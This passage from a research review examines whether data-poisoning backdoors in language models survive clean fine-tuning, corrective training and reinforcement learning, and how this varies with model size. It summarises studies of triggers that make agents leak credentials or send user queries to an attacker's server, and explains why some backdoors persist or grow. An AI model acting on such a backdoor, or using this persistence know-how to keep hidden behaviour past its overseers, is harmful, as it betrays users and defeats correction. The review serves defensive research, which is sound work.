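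The replication also shows that other training choices could easily hide an effect of model size. At one learning rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in clean training and came back later. Even when pirate training removed the backdoor, the backdoor returned once the researchers trained the model to talk normally again.

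### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

In the running example, suppose a developer fine-tunes the backdoored model on ordinary English conversations. Each training step changes the weights to make the next words in those conversations more likely. If the trigger phrase never appears, no example contradicts the rule that German follows the phrase. The rule can fade only as a side effect, when training changes weights that the model uses for both the rule and ordinary text.

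A first-order approximation makes this more precise. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably writes German after the trigger. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights $\theta$, and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean text. After one clean step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$L_b(\theta - \eta\, g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

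If the two gradients are unrelated, their dot product is about zero and clean training leaves the backdoor as it was. If they point in opposing directions, clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used an analysis of this kind to identify two factors related to whether a backdoor survives, its initial strength and its compatibility with the clean gradient. When they varied one factor and held the other roughly constant, backdoors with higher values of the varied factor survived better. Model size could affect either factor.

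Two backdoors can both have an ASR of 100 percent and still differ in initial strength, as they did in the Pythia runs of Souly and colleagues. Suppose two models always choose the more likely language, and after the trigger one gives German a probability of 90 percent and the other 99.9 percent. Both have an ASR of 100 percent, but the log-odds of German are 2.2 in the first and 6.9 in the second. If clean training lowers the log-odds by the same amount per step, the second backdoor lasts about three times as long. A larger model that had learned the same poisoned examples more thoroughly, because of its greater sample efficiency, would therefore seem to retain them better even if it forgot no more slowly. Matching models on the probability of the triggered behaviour instead of ASR would avoid this problem.

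Clean text could also interfere less with a backdoor in a larger model. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues found that ordinary text did less to disturb what larger models had learned about a rare task. Earlier research on forgetting, summarized in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), similarly suggests that the internal representations of pretrained models may become more orthogonal as the models grow, so that changing one disturbs the others less.

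The approximation leaves out a good deal, though. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.20 between the backdoor and clean gradients for a simple trigger. According to the formula, a positive similarity should slightly strengthen the backdoor, but its ASR fell from 100 to 70 percent. With another trigger, whose similarity was 0.60, the ASR stayed at 100 percent. The backdoor with the higher similarity lasted better, as the formula predicts, but the formula doesn't explain why the other one weakened. One reason may be that Cui and colleagues compared gradients only at the model's final layer. Another may be that the formula describes a single small step, while fine-tuning takes many.

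### Open models that start at 100 percent

Zhan and colleagues tested software-engineering agents with about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent issue a command that would leak credentials. They installed it with 2,345 pairs of examples, each showing the same context with and without the trigger. Every model then went through 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on software tasks.

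They measured ASR on 100 triggered inputs with one attempt each. In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random eligible position in the agent's work, as it had when they installed the backdoor. In a second test, it appeared at the first eligible position.

| Parameters | Random position, after fine-tuning | Random position, final | First position, after fine-tuning | First position, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
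| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

The ASR for random positions had been 100 percent in all three models before clean training, so fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor at every size. The largest and smallest models ended up with almost the same ASR. The middle-sized model kept more of the backdoor. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of test inputs, but it could be due to chance variation in a single training run.

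For the first position, the final attack success rate does rise with model size. But this test may measure how well each model applied the rule in an unusual place rather than how much of the rule it kept.

The 30-billion model is also not very representative of large models. It belongs to a newer series than the other two and is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Installing the backdoor also cut its success rate on a benchmark of real software problems from 33.7 to 6.7 percent, so it was no longer typical of models its size when clean training began.

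Cui and colleagues found a steep trend in the opposite direction from Hubinger's, but in much smaller models. Their backdoor made a model refuse to answer when the trigger appeared in a film review it was asked to classify. The table shows the ASR for a trigger they tuned to be easy to learn. The first round of clean training used ordinary examples of the same classification task, and the second added programming and mathematics.

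| Model | Parameters | Before clean training | After the same task | After other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 4% | 17% |

After the first round, the smallest model had kept nearly all of its backdoor and the largest almost none. After the second, the order had changed and the differences were much smaller. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ASR rose from 4 to 17 percent, much as backdoors had returned in the Llama replication. The trigger was 3 tokens long in the smallest model, 15 in the middle one and 10 in the largest, so the first-round trend may have little to do with model size.

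The way an attacker installs the backdoor can reverse the trend in the same three models. When Cui and colleagues edited the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data, the first round lowered the ASR from 69 to 48 percent in the smallest model. In the two larger models it rose slightly, from 49 to 53 percent and from 53 to 54 percent. These backdoors were weaker to begin with than the ones installed with poisoned data.

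In some cases, clean training removes a backdoor completely. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, trained Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion parameters, to answer one coding request with code containing a fixed string of random characters. After further training on harmless coding examples without that request, the model reproduced none of the string. The output had to match character by character, a stricter test than the one in *Sleeper Agents*. That doesn't fully explain the result, because the perplexity of the planted answer also rose, from close to 1 in the models that had learned it best to more than 750. Lin and colleagues attribute the removal to conflict between the clean and backdoor gradients. The planted answer was also code, so training on other code was more likely to disturb it than training on unrelated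 text.

### Forgetting of ordinary knowledge

Many more studies have measured how much models of different sizes forget ordinary knowledge and skills when they train on something new. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained networks resisted forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch, and that larger pretrained networks forgot less than smaller ones. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes in its review of the evidence that size didn't help the networks trained from scratch, and that another reported benefit of size disappeared with longer training.

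Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 combinations of models and training methods. They measured forgetting by counting the test questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracting the number expected from guessing. Larger models forgot less during instruction tuning, and marginally less during continued pretraining on code or mathematics. When models that already followed instructions were trained heavily on reasoning, neither size nor any other single factor explained how much they forgot.

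*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) reports instead that forgetting became more severe with size in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. It suggests that the larger models lost more because they started with higher scores. A larger model can lose more percentage points without losing a larger share of what it started with, as with the backdoors of Hu and colleagues.

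The comparison also depends on how much the models learn from the new training. In *RL's Razor* (2025), larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size lost a substantial part of their earlier performance when they reached high accuracy on a new science task through supervised fine-tuning. A large model may therefore seem to forget less in a fixed number of steps because it has learned less of the new task.

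*A Deafening Silence* (2026) makes a similar argument about the amount of training data. In Pythia models, the loss on earlier text rose by as much as 3.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) at 160 million parameters but only by about 0.1 at 12 billion. The paper attributes this difference to the large models having far fewer new training tokens per parameter, and describes their forgetting as "deferred rather than absent". With more training tokens, larger models forgot earlier text too.

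If backdoors fade in the same way, they will look more persistent in larger models when every model is trained on the same clean dataset. A model ten times larger would need ten times as much clean data to receive the same number of clean tokens per parameter. Zhan and colleagues gave all their models the same number of updates, so the 30-billion-parameter model received about a tenth as many clean tokens per parameter as the 3-billion-parameter one, yet its attack success rate fell just as far.

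If fine-tuning datasets don't grow in proportion to model size, backdoors could survive better in larger models in practice, even if those models have no special ability to retain them. Steps taken to keep a model from forgetting useful knowledge can also preserve a backdoor. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model of Cui and colleagues, one backdoor's attack success rate fell to 67 percent after training on unrelated tasks. When they mixed in clean examples of the original task, accuracy on that task recovered, but the attack success rate stayed at 100 percent.

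Findings about ordinary knowledge may not carry over to backdoors. New training data often uses old knowledge and skills, which helps to preserve them, but it doesn't reinforce the response to a rare trigger. On the other hand, the memorization studies suggested that training on ordinary text may hardly change the weights that respond to a rare string. The first effect would make a backdoor easier to remove than ordinary knowledge and the second would make it harder, and their balance could differ between triggers as well as between model sizes.

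### Corrective examples that contain the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can contradict the rule directly, in the running example by training the model on texts in which English follows the trigger phrase. A sample-efficient model should learn this correction quickly, so greater sample efficiency could make backdoors easier to remove as well as easier to install.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, tested this kind of correction on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 4 billion. They inserted the known trigger into clean prompts and trained the model to give the original clean answers:

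$$L = -\sum \log P(y \mid x + t)$$

Here $x$ is a clean prompt, $t$ is the trigger and $y$ is the clean answer. If training simply made the backdoored response less likely, the model would also unlearn any correct answer in that response, and poisoned code often contains one. The correction avoids this problem. Li and colleagues report that it removed the backdoors with little damage to the models' general abilities.

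*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied many more backdoors in a single model, Qwen3-8B. Training on a known trigger with harmless responses reduced the ASR to zero in 37 of 40 runs and to 1 or 2 percent in the other three. However, a model can still recognize a trigger after it stops acting on it. In one version of the correction, the researchers trained the model to point out the trigger and then decline to act on it, and all three models they checked this way still recognized the trigger every time.

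Training away one backdoor often removed others that the training examples didn't cover. The researchers installed a second backdoor with a known trigger on top of an unknown one, then trained away the second. Afterwards, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5 percent in 35 of 40 cases. Installing the second backdoor explains part of this, since that step had already erased about 56 percent of the originals. But when several backdoors had been installed together, correcting one of them directly also removed 52 of 60 others.

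The similarity of the two triggers also mattered. When both were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, installing the second backdoor always either removed the first or made the first trigger produce the second backdoor's behaviour. So corrective examples can work without containing the exact trigger, though including a similar one seems to help.

Greater sample efficiency could make later training less effective at removing a backdoor. A model that learns fine distinctions quickly might learn to answer in English after phrases similar to the trigger while still answering in German after the trigger itself. Hubinger and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training could teach models to recognize their triggers more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. Clean training also made the German backdoor of Souly and colleagues more precise.

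There is little evidence on how any of this varies with model size. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tested a related method, which removes an unknown backdoor by training away a known one, on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The attack success rate fell substantially in both, which is reassuring for defenders but doesn't show which model needed less correction. A better test would install the same backdoor at equal strength in models of several sizes and count how many corrective examples each one needs. Repeating the count with triggers that nearly match the original would show whether larger models generalize the correction or learn a narrower exception.

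### When reward strengthens a backdoor

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model trains on its own answers. If the trigger appears in the training prompts, the model will sometimes carry out the backdoored behaviour, and the reward determines whether that behaviour becomes more or less common. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor too weak to notice can become strong in this way, without the attacker altering the reinforcement learning data or the reward.

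The researchers poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model whose parameter count Anthropic hasn't published. The poisoned examples taught the models to send the user's question to the attacker's server. During reinforcement learning the server returned correct answers, so models that consulted it earned more reward. The researchers measured how often the models consulted the server in a single attempt.

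In the first experiments, the poison had no trigger. Before reinforcement learning, both models contacted the server in at most 0.2 percent of cases. Afterwards, they contacted it on nearly all training prompts. On prompts from other datasets, Qwen contacted it about 20 percent of the time and Haiku 13 percent.

The second set of experiments did use a trigger, a standard instruction for answering multiple-choice questions. Qwen's rate on new prompts containing the trigger rose from about 1 to 30 percent within 220 steps, while its rate without the trigger stayed at zero. Haiku's rate with the trigger rose from near zero to about 73 percent within 100 steps, compared with about 7 percent without it.

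The reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), explains why. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers, and only the one that consulted the server is correct. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others has about −0.6, so the update favours consulting the server. As the model consults the server more often, more groups contain such an answer, and the behaviour spreads faster. In the Qwen runs, the advantage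 of answers that consulted the server rose before the behaviour became common.

Reward can't reinforce a behaviour the model never tries. With the settings listed for Qwen, the model wrote 64 answers per step, so if it consulted the server in 0.1 percent of answers, it would do so about once every 16 steps. Its measured rate stayed at zero for the first 144 steps, or about 9,000 answers, then climbed to nearly 100 percent by step 300. When Lai and colleagues started from a checkpoint trained on a smaller share of poison, the same reinforcement learning didn't amplify the behaviour.

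The behaviour began to rise sharply in Haiku after only 40 steps, but Haiku wrote 512 answers per step, so it had produced about 20,000 by then. The low step count therefore doesn't mean that Haiku learned the behaviour from fewer trials. The two models also had different developers and training methods, so the experiment can't show an effect of size.

A trigger that appears often in training prompts would normally be a weakness for the attacker, because clean supervised fine-tuning on those prompts would show the model the right response. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts instead gives the model practice at the backdoored behaviour if that behaviour earns reward. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to suppress behaviours that lower reward and to leave unrelated ones alone. The results of Zhan and colleagues fit this. Leaking credentials didn't help their agents solve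 software problems, and reinforcement learning changed the ASR by at most one percentage point when the trigger was at random positions. The rise from 6 to 12 percent in the first-position test is small enough to be noise.

Training could amplify a backdoor either more or less in a larger model. If the larger model learns more from each poisoned example, it would be more likely to use the backdoor often enough during training for the behavior to be rewarded. But it would also solve more of the training problems unaided, and consulting the server brings no advantage if every answer in a group is correct. Lai and colleagues suggest that an attacker could still outperform a very capable model by looking up the published answers to public datasets. Amplification should then depend on the gap between the model's own accuracy and its accuracy with the server. Researchers could measure this effect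 in models of several sizes that start out contacting the server at the same rate.
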